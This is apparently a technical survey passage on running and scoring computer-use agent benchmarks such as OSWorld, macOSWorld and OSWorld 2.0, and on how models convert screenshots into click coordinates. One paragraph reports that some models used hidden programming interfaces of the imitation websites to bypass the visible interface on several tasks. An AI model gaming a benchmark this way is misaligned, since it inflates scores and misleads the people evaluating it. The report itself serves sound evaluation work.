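The tests themselves were fairly cheap to run. Bonatti and colleagues mainly used Azure machines with eight cores and 32 GB of memory, which cost $0.384 an hour each in August 2024. Running fifty of them for 20 minutes would cost about $6.40, not counting model fees. The median run took 6.5 minutes with the fastest agent configuration and 82 minutes with the slowest, which used an image-recognition model running on CPUs instead of GPUs.

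A more serious problem with the original version, which He and colleagues found, was that it did not reset the virtual machine between tasks. For example, one task asks the agent to change the display language of VS Code to Arabic. If the agent succeeds, later VS Code tasks may start with Arabic menus. The benchmark divides its tasks among the available machines, so the number of machines affects which tasks follow one another and which inherit such changes. The revised version by He and colleagues restores a snapshot before every task.

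Even with the right snapshot restored, a task can't test an agent if the starting state already meets the goal. When Zhou and colleagues ran Windows Agent Arena, they left out three tasks because the evaluator marked them as passed before the agent had done anything.

Fast resets are harder to arrange for macOS because its license ties it to Apple hardware. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 202 tasks across 30 applications, with instructions in five languages. The benchmark uses macOS machines hosted by AWS and connects to them through remote-control software. Each task has its own preparation settings for restoring the system.

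*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a newer macOS benchmark, reports that macOSWorld uses physical Macs and needs 15 minutes to restore one before each task. At that rate, the resets for 202 tasks on one machine would take more than 50 hours. *MacArena*, another macOS benchmark, reports instead that macOSWorld uses virtual machines, which are designed for Intel-type processors and can't run on Apple's current chips. Either way, a laboratory can't easily reproduce the tests on the computers it already has. MacArena uses Apple's virtualization software on current Macs.

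Fu and colleagues run macOS in QEMU inside Docker. Their machines share a base image through copy-on-write, and each starts within 30 seconds and uses about 1 GB of disk space. After a task, the system deletes the container and its changes. At 30 seconds each, 202 resets would take 1.7 hours. They compare their system with macOSArena, an earlier benchmark that also uses QEMU and Docker but copies a 40 GB disk for every machine and takes five minutes to start. Sixteen machines would need 640 GB with macOSArena, but about 16 GB plus the shared image with Fu and colleagues' system. A laboratory that wants to comply with Apple's license still needs Apple hardware.

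### Running hundreds of desktops for training

Training needs far more machines than testing because, in reinforcement learning, an agent may attempt the same task many times, and each attempt needs its own computer. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that preparing the machines typically took 5 to 10 minutes for each training step, while expensive graphics chips sat idle. The researchers started preparing the next set of machines while the model was still learning from the last one. Together with other improvements, this made training three to five times faster.

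Qin and colleagues create all the machines before training begins. Each server keeps a pool of 128, and the system resets a machine after each task and returns it to the pool. Before creating a new machine, the system checks that the server has enough free memory. Linux's default settings allow too few open files and network connections for 128 virtual machines, which caused failures with no error message until the team raised the limits.

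They found that running many desktops on one large server is cheaper than running a few on each of many small ones. Desktops rarely need the processor at the same moment, so a large group can share processors and is limited first by memory, which is much cheaper to add. For 128 desktops, the daily cost fell from about $300 with one desktop per server to about $30 with 64 per server. The lowest cost they measured was $0.23 per desktop per day, on a server with 88 cores and 768 GB of memory, compared with $2.10 on a server with less memory.

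Qin and colleagues used 1,024 desktops to record agents attempting office, browsing and programming tasks in 121 seconds, compared with about 32 hours without parallel machines. Renting the computers cost $43. The 121 seconds exclude setup time, so the figure measures how well the system runs tasks in parallel but not how long the whole job took.

### Replacing the virtual machine

Some teams have tried to save more by giving up separate virtual machines. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt OSWorld's desktop as a container, which doesn't need a complete operating system of its own. OSWorld distributes its machine as a finished disk image with no instructions for building it, so they had to work out which applications it contained and how each was configured. Yan and colleagues also let environments share one running copy of any program that can safely serve several of them, while each environment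 keeps its own files, settings and display.

The table compares these systems with standard ways of running OSWorld. The teams used different hardware and measured slightly different things, so the fairest comparison is between the two rows from the same team.

| System | Time to prepare | Memory per desktop | Disk space per desktop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld virtual machine, measured by Zhou and colleagues | 29.3 s | 3.8 GB | 31 GB in total |
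| Their container | 21.3 s | 0.6 GB | 6.8 GB in total |
| OSWorld in Docker, measured by Yan and colleagues | 20.75 s | 2,654 MiB | 63 MiB added |
| Their shared system | 5.84 s | 837 MiB | 29 MiB added |

Zhou and colleagues' container saves much more memory than time. A server with 128 GB of memory could run about 33 of the virtual machines or more than 200 of the containers, if the desktops stayed idle and memory were the only limit. Busy desktops would need more memory, so fewer would fit.

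Yan and colleagues also found that copy-on-write doesn't solve the memory problem. In a test with eight copies of a website, it cut changeable storage from 53 to 25 GiB but reduced the memory used by the website's software by only about a tenth. Sharing the running software then cut that memory by more than three-quarters.

Sharing programs makes resets riskier, because an action sent before the reset can arrive after it and change the new state. Yan and colleagues' system stops accepting actions for the environment being reset, lets unfinished ones complete, prepares a clean state and then switches to it. In 100 stress tests, this procedure prevented any mixing of old and new states. Without it, the states mixed in all 100.

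A cheaper desktop is useful for testing only if agents score the same on it. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 models on 332 OSWorld tasks in both the original virtual machine and their container. The scores differed by 2.7 percentage points on average and 5.0 at most, and the models ranked in nearly the same order. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 72.3% to 67.9% in the container, a net loss of about 15 tasks. The container is therefore good for ranking models whose scores are far apart, but a container score shouldn't be compared with one from the original virtual machine when they differ by only a few points.

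The evidence for Yan and colleagues' system is weaker. All four models they tested on OSWorld scored higher with their system than in Docker. Three gained about three points, and the fourth, Muse-Glimmer-30B, rose from 24.4% to 34.4%. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that sharing programs preserves performance, but an exact replacement should give roughly the same scores. The Docker setup may have broken down more often, which would have lowered its scores because they counted unresolved technical errors as failures, but their results don't establish whether this happened.

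Small differences like these matter less for training, because the agent can practice on an imperfect copy and then be tested on the original. Zhou and colleagues provide more than 30,000 practice tasks for their containers, including 10,910 from *CUA-Gym* (2026). *CUA-Gym* generates imitation web applications that testers can reset and many tasks can share.

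## State that a snapshot does not restore: websites, accounts and time

One OSWorld task asks the agent to find the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend. If a tester runs it twice from the same snapshot, a month apart, every file and setting in the virtual machine starts out the same. But by the second run, "next weekend" means different dates, the prices have changed, and the booking site may have a new layout, so the same agent could pass one run and fail the other.

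A snapshot can't restore the part of a task's starting state that is on other companies' servers, and the tester can't reset it either. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of tasks use live data, but other tasks also depend on the internet. When Google Drive blocked downloads of OSWorld's task files, even a spreadsheet task that never opened a browser could fail during setup.

### How websites break tasks

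Some websites block the agent. XLANG Lab found that Google's search page and some shopping sites identified test machines as robots and either denied them access or showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Access can also depend on the machine's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. NBA.com restricted visitors by location, and connections to Steam, an online store for computer games, timed out. Two laboratories in different countries could therefore run the same agent from the same snapshot at the same time and get different scores.

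Other changes don't affect the agent but break the evaluator. In the hotel task, the scoring script found parts of the TripAdvisor page by their exact XPaths, which are routes through the nested parts of a web page, such as "the second link in the third box". If TripAdvisor adds a banner at the top, the third box may become the fourth, and the script finds the wrong text or nothing. Epoch AI points out that a change to the site's structure would make this task impossible to pass.

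A website can also remove the feature a task depends on. Speedtest.net, which measures internet speed, used to let visitors export their results as a CSV file (a table stored as plain text). It later removed this option, which XLANG Lab says effectively changed the task. An agent that looked for the missing button and then output FAIL would be right, but it would score 0 until someone marked the task as impossible.

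Some tasks stop working because time passes. A task that asks for a booking on a fixed date fails once that date is in the past, and a task that names a place fails if the place stops taking reservations. AndroidWorld can avoid such problems by setting the phone's clock to a fixed date, because its apps keep their data on the phone. A live booking site uses its own clock, so changing the date on the virtual machine wouldn't make past dates bookable. Changing the date could also stop the browser from opening secure websites, because browsers use the machine's date to check whether a site's security certificate is valid.

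### Tasks that need a Google account

OSWorld's eight Google Drive tasks keep files on Google's servers, so a tester needs a real Google account to run them. OSWorld's *SETUP GUIDELINE* recommends registering a new, blank account and turning off two-step verification, because leaving it on can make the setup fail. If an agent deletes a folder from the account, restoring the virtual machine doesn't bring it back, so the setup has to reset the account separately.

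The guide also warns testers not to share an account, because simultaneous runs can interfere with each other's resets and scoring. For example, one tester's setup might clear the account just after another tester's agent has uploaded the required file. That agent would then fail a task it had done correctly.

These tasks can fail even with a private account. Xie and colleagues list several causes on OSWorld's project page, including firewalls, regional restrictions and Google's limits on how often a program can make requests. Sign-in can also fail when the IP address changes. In cloud testing, the reset itself can cause this, because it restores the disk on a new machine, which often gets a new address.

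### What the 2025 repairs gave up

XLANG Lab tried to fix many of these problems in OSWorld-Verified. The repairs made failures less likely, but the lab kept most of the live websites, which can change again.

For websites that block robots, the team added a setting that sends a task's traffic through a proxy, another computer whose address the website sees instead of the test machine's. The project page provides a configuration for DataImpulse, a commercial proxy service. A proxy can get the agent past a block, but it is another outside service that can fail or change, and scores may depend on which proxy a laboratory uses. For tasks that require human verification, XLANG Lab assigned a single fixed IP address, which presumably makes those tasks harder to spread across many machines.

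Some websites were so heavily protected against bots that the team replaced them. One task now uses the ticket seller Ticketek instead of SeatGeek. The job is similar but the pages are different, so results from before and after the switch come from slightly different tasks. Ticketek could also start blocking bots.

To make evaluators less sensitive to redesigns, XLANG Lab changed some to check the page's URL instead of its structure. The URL of a rental car search, for example, may contain the airport and the dates, which often stay the same when the site moves its buttons. One new function also accepts a URL that approximately matches the expected one. But a URL may leave out something the user asked for, such as the order of the results, and a loose match may accept the wrong page. URLs can also change, as they did on Apple's product comparison page.

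The team also improved how evaluators handle relative dates. One task asks for cars available in Boston "from the 10th to the 11th of next month". The evaluator must calculate those dates when the task runs, so the instruction doesn't expire. As a result, the agent searches for different dates every month and may find different cars. XLANG Lab also extended the booking periods in some tasks from four months to at least eight to make availability more likely. In one reservation task, it substituted another location for Albion Basin, which was no longer available.

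Other tasks received only a warning, a field called `possibility_of_env_change` that marks their websites as likely to change. Testers can use it to decide which tasks to check when a score changes unexpectedly.

Xie and colleagues accept results with or without the eight Google Drive tasks on the official leaderboard, and Epoch AI notes that most evaluations leave them out. The choice can affect the score. Suppose an agent passes 250 of the other 361 tasks:

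| How the tester handles the eight tasks | Score |
|---|---:|
| Leaves them out | 250 of 361, or 69.3% |
| Includes them, and all eight fail during setup | 250 of 369, or 67.8% |
| Includes them, and the agent passes all eight | 258 of 369, or 69.9% |

The scores differ by up to about two percentage points, even though the agent did equally well on everything else. Leaving the tasks out makes the test easier to repeat, but the test then no longer covers handling files in an online account, which is a common kind of work.

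XLANG Lab concluded that a future benchmark should monitor its tasks continuously and use more simulated websites. The lab was already building some simulated pages in 2025, and OSWorld 2.0 uses simulated websites much more widely.

### Websites that the testers control

OSWorld 2.0 includes 31 websites that testers run themselves, such as an email service, a bank and a team chat. Most imitate a real website under a different name, such as MailHub for Gmail, TeamChat for Slack and TravelHub for Booking.com. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the new names avoid trademark and phishing concerns and make it less likely that an agent will close a tab and then go to the real Gmail by mistake. GitLab and the teaching platform Moodle keep their names because anyone can install the real software on their own server.

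Each website runs in its own container. A program called Caddy sends each browser request to the right container based on the site's name. Many of the websites share a template that includes the pages the agent sees and a programming interface for testers. Testers can use this interface to load or reset a site's contents, transfer files and check that the site is running.

The template stores the contents of a website as JSON, a text format for structured data. An invented and much simplified example for an email site might look like this:

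```
{
  "metadata": { "site": "MailHub" },
  "data": {
    "inbox": [
      { "from": "Hotel", "subject": "Your receipt" }
    ],
    "sent": []
  }
}
```

A task that uses this email site would run as follows:

1. The setup starts the website and loads the JSON file, so the inbox contains exactly one message.
2. The browser receives a cookie called `user_id`, which identifies this run. The website uses the cookie to decide whose messages to show.
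3. The agent reads the message and sends a reply through the ordinary web page. The website adds the reply to the "sent" list.
4. After the run, the evaluator reads the final JSON, along with any files that the agent uploaded, and checks them against the task's requirements.
5. A reset removes the changed contents and the uploaded files, and the next setup loads a fresh copy.

The cookie prevents the conflicts that occur when testers share a Google account. Two agents can use the same copy of MailHub at the same time, but each has its own inbox and files. If one agent deletes every message, the other's inbox doesn't change.

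Reading the JSON also makes scoring more reliable. The evaluator doesn't need to search a web page for the reply, so moving a button or adding a banner can't break the check. It can check details that the page may not show.

Task designers can create these starting states on a page called `/state-manage`, where they open a website, edit its contents, save the result and download it as JSON. They can prepare matching records on several sites, such as a hotel receipt in the email inbox and the same payment in the bank account, which they couldn't add to a real bank's records.

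### The open web is still available

Agents in OSWorld 2.0 can still visit the rest of the internet, for example to search for instructions, read a program's manual or download a tool. These pages can change between runs, and a search engine can show a CAPTCHA. In the experiments in *OSWORLD 2.0*, all web traffic went through a residential proxy, which makes it appear to come from a home internet connection. Sites may be less likely to block such traffic, but the proxy doesn't stop their contents from changing.

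The remaining changes probably matter less than they did in the original OSWorld, because the testers control the websites that hold the main task information. If a manual disappears from the web, an agent may be able to find another or work without it. In the original benchmark, an agent had no alternative when a task required a particular page on a live site.

Testers can reduce the problem further by using only tasks that don't need the internet. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on such an "offline" subset of OSWorld 2.0. Dropping the online tasks makes the test more repeatable, but scores on the subset aren't directly comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

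### Control and realism

Imitation websites are better than live ones for comparing agents. If two agents start with the same inbox and the same bank records, a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the agents. Testers can also make the same change to a website for every agent during a task, which would be hard to arrange on a live website. In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, for example, a new email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do.

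But imitation websites leave out some of the difficulties of real ones. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel needs it to cope with CAPTCHAs, expired logins and unfamiliar layouts. Designers can add some difficulties, such as the moving pop-up that an agent must close on TravelHub, but they can't add problems they haven't thought of, and live websites produce these all the time. Success on TravelHub is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can use Booking.com than success on Booking.com itself.

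*OSWORLD 2.0* acknowledges that agents may also learn to exploit features that exist only in the imitation websites. Many of the sites share a template, so an agent that learned how one stores its contents might use the same trick on others. In the benchmark's experiments, GPT-5.5 used hidden programming interfaces to get around the visible interface on 6 of the 108 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 3.

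For a benchmark meant mainly to rank agents, the added control probably outweighs these drawbacks. Testers who want to know how an agent will perform on real websites still need to test it there. Those results will go out of date sooner, and testers should report when and from where the agent connected.

### Keeping track of versions

Testers can control a website and still change it later, for example to fix a mistake. Each official release of OSWorld 2.0 therefore has a manifest, a file that records exactly which versions belong together. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, it specifies:

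- the version of the task files, with a hash for checking them (a short code, computed from a file's contents, that changes if the file changes);
- the version of the website code;
- the version of the OSWorld code that runs the tests;
- the Ubuntu image for each service that can host the virtual machines.

A score can change if a new website version moves a button or a new Ubuntu image contains a different version of LibreOffice. When the maintainers correct an error, they create a new release and leave the old one unchanged. Each run records which release it used, so a tester can later check whether two results came from the same one.

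The original OSWorld didn't have this separation. XLANG Lab replaced the old version in place with OSWorld-Verified and asked testers to compare results from the latest version only with other updated results. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had revised about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 update, and described these continuing changes as highly unusual for a benchmark of this kind. If a revision fixes a task that was impossible to pass, a newer agent can score higher without being more capable.

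Scores from different releases aren't comparable, even when the releases are versioned. *OSWORLD 2.0* used the June 24, 2026 release for its experiments, and many later results use the August 8 release. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, warns that the two releases have different tasks and grading. A higher score on the later release could come from a better agent, a changed test, or both.

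Results can differ even when testers name the same release. OpenAI lists a partial score of 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the August release's offline subset, and the benchmark's team reproduced that result. Vellum, a software company, lists Anthropic's figure for the same model on the August release as 75.4%. That figure comes from Anthropic's comparison with Claude Fable 5.1, and both OpenAI and Steel.dev note that the Fable 5.1 evaluation used modified tasks and grading. These changes may explain much of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline subset, between the two Opus 5 figures.

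To compare an old agent with a new one, testers need to run both on the same release with the same settings, which can be expensive. The best-scoring configuration in the June experiments cost about $72 per task, so rerunning it on all 108 tasks would cost about $7,800.

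## How a model turns a screenshot into a click

An agent can fail by clicking a few pixels away from its target, even when the machine, the websites and the task files are in order. It can lose precision at several points between the screenshot and the click. General-purpose models learned to locate points on a screen only recently. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in October 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could give the coordinates of points in a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do.

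### Shrinking the screenshot

Models limit the size of the images they accept, so the scaffold often has to shrink the screenshot. Suppose it shrinks a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to 1280 by 720, a third of the original width and height. An icon 24 pixels wide on the real screen is then 8 pixels wide in the image. If the model aims for the icon's center and misses by 5 pixels, the click is off by 15 pixels on the real screen. It lands outside the icon, which extends only 12 pixels from its center.

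The table repeats the calculation for larger images, assuming the model still misses by 5 pixels in the image it receives.

| Image the model receives | Width of the icon in that image | Miss on the real screen | Does the click hit? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1280 × 720 | 8 pixels | 15 pixels | No |
| 1456 × 819 | 9 pixels | 13 pixels | No |
| 2576 × 1449 | 16 pixels | 7 pixels | Yes |
| 3840 × 2160 | 24 pixels | 5 pixels | Yes |

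The two middle rows follow from the size limits in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. For a 16:9 screen, older Claude models accept at most 1456 by 819 pixels, and newer ones accept up to 2576 by 1449. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.4 allows 10.24 million pixels, enough for the full 3840-by-2160 screen. The newer Claude models can take OSWorld's 1920-by-1080 screen without shrinking it.

Shrinking also removes detail. *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox that shrinks to about 5 pixels wide, which leaves little room to show whether it is ticked. However, larger images cost more to process. The guide recommends starting with 1280 by 720 for the Claude 4.6 models and 1920 by 1080 for Opus 4.7.

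### From patches to numbers

The model doesn't process the image pixel by pixel. An image encoder, the part of the model that handles pictures, first divides it into square patches. Claude's patches are 28 pixels on a side, and each one counts as a visual token. An image therefore uses

⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 1280-by-720 image, that is 46 × 26, or 1,196 tokens.

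The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents its contents. The language model processes these lists together with the instruction and each patch's position. The 8-pixel icon covers only about 8% of a patch, so the model has to work out both which patch contains the icon and where in that patch it is.

Most models then write the coordinate as text, one token after another, just as they write a sentence. *SeeClick* (2024), an early model for clicking on screenshots, gave answers such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", where the numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height. Earlier work had added 1,000 special tokens for positions to the vocabulary, but *SeeClick* treated the numbers as ordinary text.

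Anthropic advises developers to put the instruction before the screenshot, so that the model already has a description of the target when it processes the image. It reports that this order improves click accuracy.

### Scaling the answer back to the screen

The model's coordinate refers to the image it received, so the scaffold has to convert it:

x on the screen = x in the image × screen width / image width

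The same formula works for y, with heights in place of widths. In the earlier example, an answer of (427, 310) becomes (1281, 930).

The calculation goes wrong if the scaffold has the wrong image size. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, a test of how well models understand spatial instructions, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all shrank large screenshots on their servers without notice. Suppose a scaffold sends a 1920-by-1080 screenshot and the service shrinks it to 1456 by 819. A button at x = 1500 moves to about x = 1138. If the model locates the button perfectly and the scaffold uses that coordinate unchanged, the click lands 362 pixels too far left. A click on a button near the left edge would be off by much less, so the model can seem to be aiming inconsistently. Jahin and Parvez avoided the problem by resizing the screenshots themselves and scaling the model's coordinates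 back to the original size.

Anthropic's current computer-use tools reject oversized screenshots instead of shrinking them, so testers notice the problem. Macs with Retina displays need a further correction because their screenshots have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system used for clicks. A low score from a new scaffold may come from an error in converting coordinates, which testers can check for by drawing the model's clicks on the original screenshots.

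### Rounding on a grid of 1,000 steps

Some models give positions on a grid instead of in pixels, so the same numbers work for any screen size. According to Google's *Computer use* guide, Gemini models return coordinates from 0 to 1,000. The scaffold divides each coordinate by 1,000, multiplies it by the screen's width or height, and rounds down to a whole pixel.

On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one step of the grid covers 3.84 pixels. Position 500 becomes pixel 1920 and position 501 becomes pixel 1923, so the model cannot click pixel 1921 or 1922. This hardly matters for a 24-pixel icon, which is about six steps wide, but it can matter for the border between two spreadsheet columns, where the area that responds to the mouse may be only a few pixels wide.

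Rounding coordinates to two decimal places, as in *SeeClick*'s example, would put neighboring positions on this screen 38 pixels apart, so the whole icon could fall between them. The newer model *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) uses three decimal places, which gives the same spacing as a grid of 1,000 steps.

The grids also differ slightly between models. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) describes a scale from 0 to 1000. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of media-editing tasks, reports that the later Qwen3-VL can use either a grid from 0 to 999 or the pixels of the resized image. Dividing by 1000 instead of 999 shifts a click by less than 4 pixels on the 3840-pixel screen. Mistaking grid coordinates for pixels is far more serious, because 500, the middle of the grid, would become a click near the left edge of the screen.

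### Choosing a numbered element

An agent can avoid coordinates if the scaffold gives it a list of things to click. In Set-of-Mark, the scaffold draws numbered boxes around the buttons, links and fields in the screenshot. The model answers with a number, such as 17, and the scaffold clicks the center of box 17. The scaffold can also number the entries in the accessibility tree and look up the position of the one the model chooses, without drawing on the image.

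Agashe, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Agent S*, used the tree in this way because they considered the models of the time unable to pinpoint elements in an image. They also tried to fill its gaps. A text-recognition program read the words in the screenshot, and the scaffold added any block of text that wasn't already in the tree. To check for duplicates, it measured how much two boxes overlapped:

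overlap = area the two boxes share / total area they cover together

Two identical boxes score 1, and two boxes that don't touch score 0.

These methods remove small aiming errors, but only if the right element has a box. Text recognition can add a box for a missing menu label but not for an icon without words. A photograph open in an image editor may be a single element in the accessibility tree, so a model that needs to click on a face in it has no box for the face. On a crowded screen, the numbered labels can also cover text that the model needs to read.

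Jahin and Parvez measured how much the boxes can help by marking just two candidates on each screenshot, one of them correct. The share of right answers rose by 35 to 57 percentage points. They point out that this is a best case, because a real agent would have to do most of the work of narrowing down the candidates itself.

Most new desktop agents work with coordinates, but choosing from a list is still useful in a browser, where the page's code describes its elements. One of OpenAI's current tools lets a program give the model a page's text and a named reference for each control. The model can then specify a click on "save" without knowing where the button is.

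### Using a separate model to find the target

Some scaffolds divide the work between a planner and a grounder. The planner decides what to do next and describes the target in words. The grounder receives the screenshot and the description, and returns a coordinate. This lets developers use a strong general model for planning and a smaller model, trained only to find things on screens, for clicking.

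*GoClick* (2026), a paper on a small grounding model, lists the kinds of description such a model has to handle: position ("the button at the top right"), appearance ("the blue submit button"), function ("the login field") or a combination of these. A poor description can cause a wrong click even if the grounder is perfectly accurate. If the planner writes "the close button" while two windows are open, the grounder may pick the wrong window, because those three words may be all the information it receives about the task. The planner can also describe a control that isn't on the screen, and many grounders will return a coordinate anyway.

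In Anthropic's internal tests, its mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than the larger Opus 4.6, although Opus was better at reasoning. Anthropic suggested that complex systems could use one model to plan and Sonnet or the smaller Haiku to click. Opus 4.7 was roughly as precise as Sonnet 4.6, so there is less reason to divide the work as general models improve.

### Taking a closer look

A model can also find the rough area first and then look at an enlarged crop of it. Suppose the scaffold cuts a region of 960 by 540 pixels out of the 3840-by-2160 screen, with its top left corner at (1920, 540), and enlarges it to 1280 by 720. The 24-pixel icon is now 32 pixels wide instead of 8. If the model clicks at (400, 300) in the crop, the scaffold converts the position back:

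x = 1920 + 400 × 960 / 1280 = 2220

y = 540 + 300 × 540 / 720 = 765

A 5-pixel error in the crop becomes an error of less than 4 pixels on the screen, well inside the icon.

*GUI-Lens* (2026) crops in several steps, using each crop as the input for the next. Each extra crop takes time, and if an early one leaves out the target, the later ones can't recover it. Crops can also remove context. If two panels each have a Delete button, a crop of one button may not show which panel it belongs to. *RankGround* (2026) reduces the delay by using a small model to choose the region, so the large model runs only once.

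Anthropic's zoom tool returns an enlarged picture of a region, but the model still has to give its click in the coordinates of the full screenshot. Zooming can therefore help the model see which of two tiny icons is the right one, but it doesn't reduce the aiming error as clicking inside a crop does. For very small targets, Anthropic also suggests using the keyboard or making the interface larger.

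Splitting a screenshot into tiles doesn't seem to be enough to make clicks more accurate. Anthropic tried sending the tiles separately and saw no improvement, and drawing a coordinate grid over the image did not reliably help either.

### Choosing a region of the image directly

Because the encoder has already divided the screenshot into patches, a model can score the patches instead of writing out coordinates. Some models, such as GUI-Actor, have an added component that does the scoring. Others, such as GUI-AIMA, use attention, which is how a language model weighs the relevance of each part of its input to the part it is processing. The patch with the highest score shows roughly where to click.

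A patch is a coarse answer, and it becomes coarser when the screenshot has been shrunk. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PixelOne*, kept the screenshot at full size and added a second choice. Their model compares each patch with the instruction and gives it the score

score = 10 × cos(patch, instruction) + b,

where the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and b is a constant. The model takes the best patch, which is 32 pixels on a side, and a small added component then scores each of its 1,024 pixels. The click goes to the pixel with the highest score.

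This model learned from a teacher model that zooms in on the target. The teacher divides the screenshot into a 4-by-4 grid, keeps the two most likely cells, and searches an enlarged view of each with an 8-by-8 grid. It then repeats the zoom once. Keeping two cells gives it a chance to recover from a wrong first choice, but the search runs the language model three times and the image encoder five times for each target. This model learns to match the teacher's probabilities in a single pass, so the slow search is needed only during training.

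The main benefit is speed. The version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) took 0.32 seconds per target, compared with 1.5 seconds for Qwen3.5-4B, a general model of the same size that writes coordinates as text. Not every single-pass model is this fast, since GUI-AIMA took 2.1 seconds in the same comparison. The time saved matters less when a large planner takes many seconds per step.

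Keeping the full image also gives the model more patches to process. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, a 3840-by-2160 screenshot has 8,160 patches, compared with 920 for a 1280-by-720 version. Two faster models that Tian and colleagues describe, GUI-Decisions and GUI-Swift, shrink the screenshot and choose among a fixed number of horizontal and vertical positions, so each position covers more pixels on a larger screen.

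### Learning where things are

To learn grounding, a model needs many screenshots in which someone or something has recorded the position of each element. For each example, *SeeClick* gives the model a screenshot s and a description x, and trains it to produce the position y. Training minimizes

loss = −log p(y | s, x),

where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, written out as text. The loss is small when the model already considers that answer likely.

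Examples are easiest to collect from web pages. A page's code contains the text of each link or button, and a program can get the element's exact position from the browser, so it can pair descriptions with positions without anyone labeling them by hand. UGround, another grounding model, used about 700,000 web pages.

 OS-Atlas extended the approach to desktop programs, where the accessibility tree can supply the names and positions.

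Programs can also generate examples. Jedi, a 2025 model, learned partly from synthetic interfaces, whose element positions are known because a program drew them. Its training set has about 7.5 million examples, judging by figures in *Beyond Clicking* (Liao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Training the larger version took 1,920 hours of computing on H100 chips.

Pairs like these teach a model where the Save button is but not when to press it. UI-TARS and OpenCUA therefore also learned from recordings of people doing whole tasks, which are slower to collect.

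### Rewarding any point inside the target

Training on a single correct coordinate penalizes some clicks that would work. If the recorded answer is the center of a wide button, the loss treats a click near the left end as an error, even though it would also press the button. The loss also doesn't directly account for distance, so it can penalize an answer that is one pixel off as much as one on the other side of the screen.

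Reinforcement learning can reward the result instead. GTA1 and GUI-R1, both from 2025, reward a point inside the target's box. If the box runs from x₁ to x₂ and from y₁ to y₂, the reward for a click at (x, y) is

R = 1 if x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂, and R = 0 otherwise.

In a common training method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same example, and each attempt is compared with the group:

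advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts hit the box. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of 1.73 and each miss −0.58. Training then makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely.

If all eight attempts miss, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the example, even if one missed by a single pixel. This is most likely with tiny targets, where the model most needs practice. Training on recorded answers first makes a hit more likely. *RankGround* describes a model, GUI-ARP, that combines both kinds of training and learns to request another look at the image.

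The reward is also wrong wherever the box doesn't match the clickable area. For example, when a link wraps onto a second line, a rectangle around the whole link includes empty space, and a click there earns full reward but does nothing on the real page.

Tian and colleagues train their model on the target's box without reinforcement learning. They raise the total probability of all patches that overlap the box. For pixels, a high total isn't enough, because the model clicks the single most likely one. In their example, ten pixels inside the target each have a probability of 0.09 and one pixel outside has 0.10, so the model misses even though the target has 90% of the probability. They therefore use a loss that trains the model to rank the best pixels inside the box above every competing pixel outside it in the same patch.

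### Dragging, selecting text and placing the cursor

A drag can fail if the model misses either the start point or the end point. If it hits each point 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it hits both only 81% of the time. When a target moves while the agent is working, the agent also has to get the timing right.

Selecting text by dragging is especially hard because the drag has to start and end between particular characters. The data used to train models to click helps little with this, because a web page's code gives the position of a paragraph but usually not of a sentence within it. Liao and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of UGround's screenshots had more than 25 text elements.

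GUI-Drag was built to fill this gap, with 161,000 examples made from screenshots. A language model wrote instructions such as "Drag to select the last sentence", and text recognition located each word. The model then identified the first and last words of the passage, which gave the start and end of the drag. It also checked the results, and people inspected about 5% of them.

Existing models, including OpenAI's Computer Use Agent, often clicked when they should have dragged. Training the Jedi models further on GUI-Drag, mixed with a tenth of Jedi's original data, improved their text selection without making them worse at clicking. For the larger model, this took about 350 hours on H100 chips, less than a fifth of the time Jedi's original training took.

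When a drag to select text goes slightly past the end of a line, many programs end the selection at the last character, so Liao and colleagues count such a drag as correct. In the middle of a line, the same overshoot would select an extra letter.

An agent can often select text without dragging. A double click usually selects a word, and a triple click often selects a line or paragraph. For a longer passage, the agent can click at the start and Shift-click at the end. This still takes two accurate clicks, but the agent can check the first before making the second. Anthropic's tools have separate actions for pressing and releasing the mouse button, so an agent can take a screenshot mid-drag and correct the endpoint before releasing.

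Placing the cursor between two characters takes similar precision. A click normally puts the cursor in the nearest gap, so if each character is 8 pixels wide, the click has to land within about 4 pixels of the right gap. If the screenshot is shrunk threefold, that margin is little more than 1 pixel in the image the model receives. The keyboard is often more reliable. An agent can click anywhere on the line, press Home to reach its start, and press the right arrow once for each character, though it then has to count the characters correctly. To correct a word, it can use find and replace without placing the cursor.

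## Tests of clicking on still screenshots

Researchers can measure how accurately a model clicks without running a live desktop. They give the model a saved screenshot and an instruction, such as "switch to weekly view in the calendar" (*GUI-Actor*, 2025), and it returns a point. The point is correct if it falls inside a box that an annotator has drawn around the right control. The score is the share of correct points.

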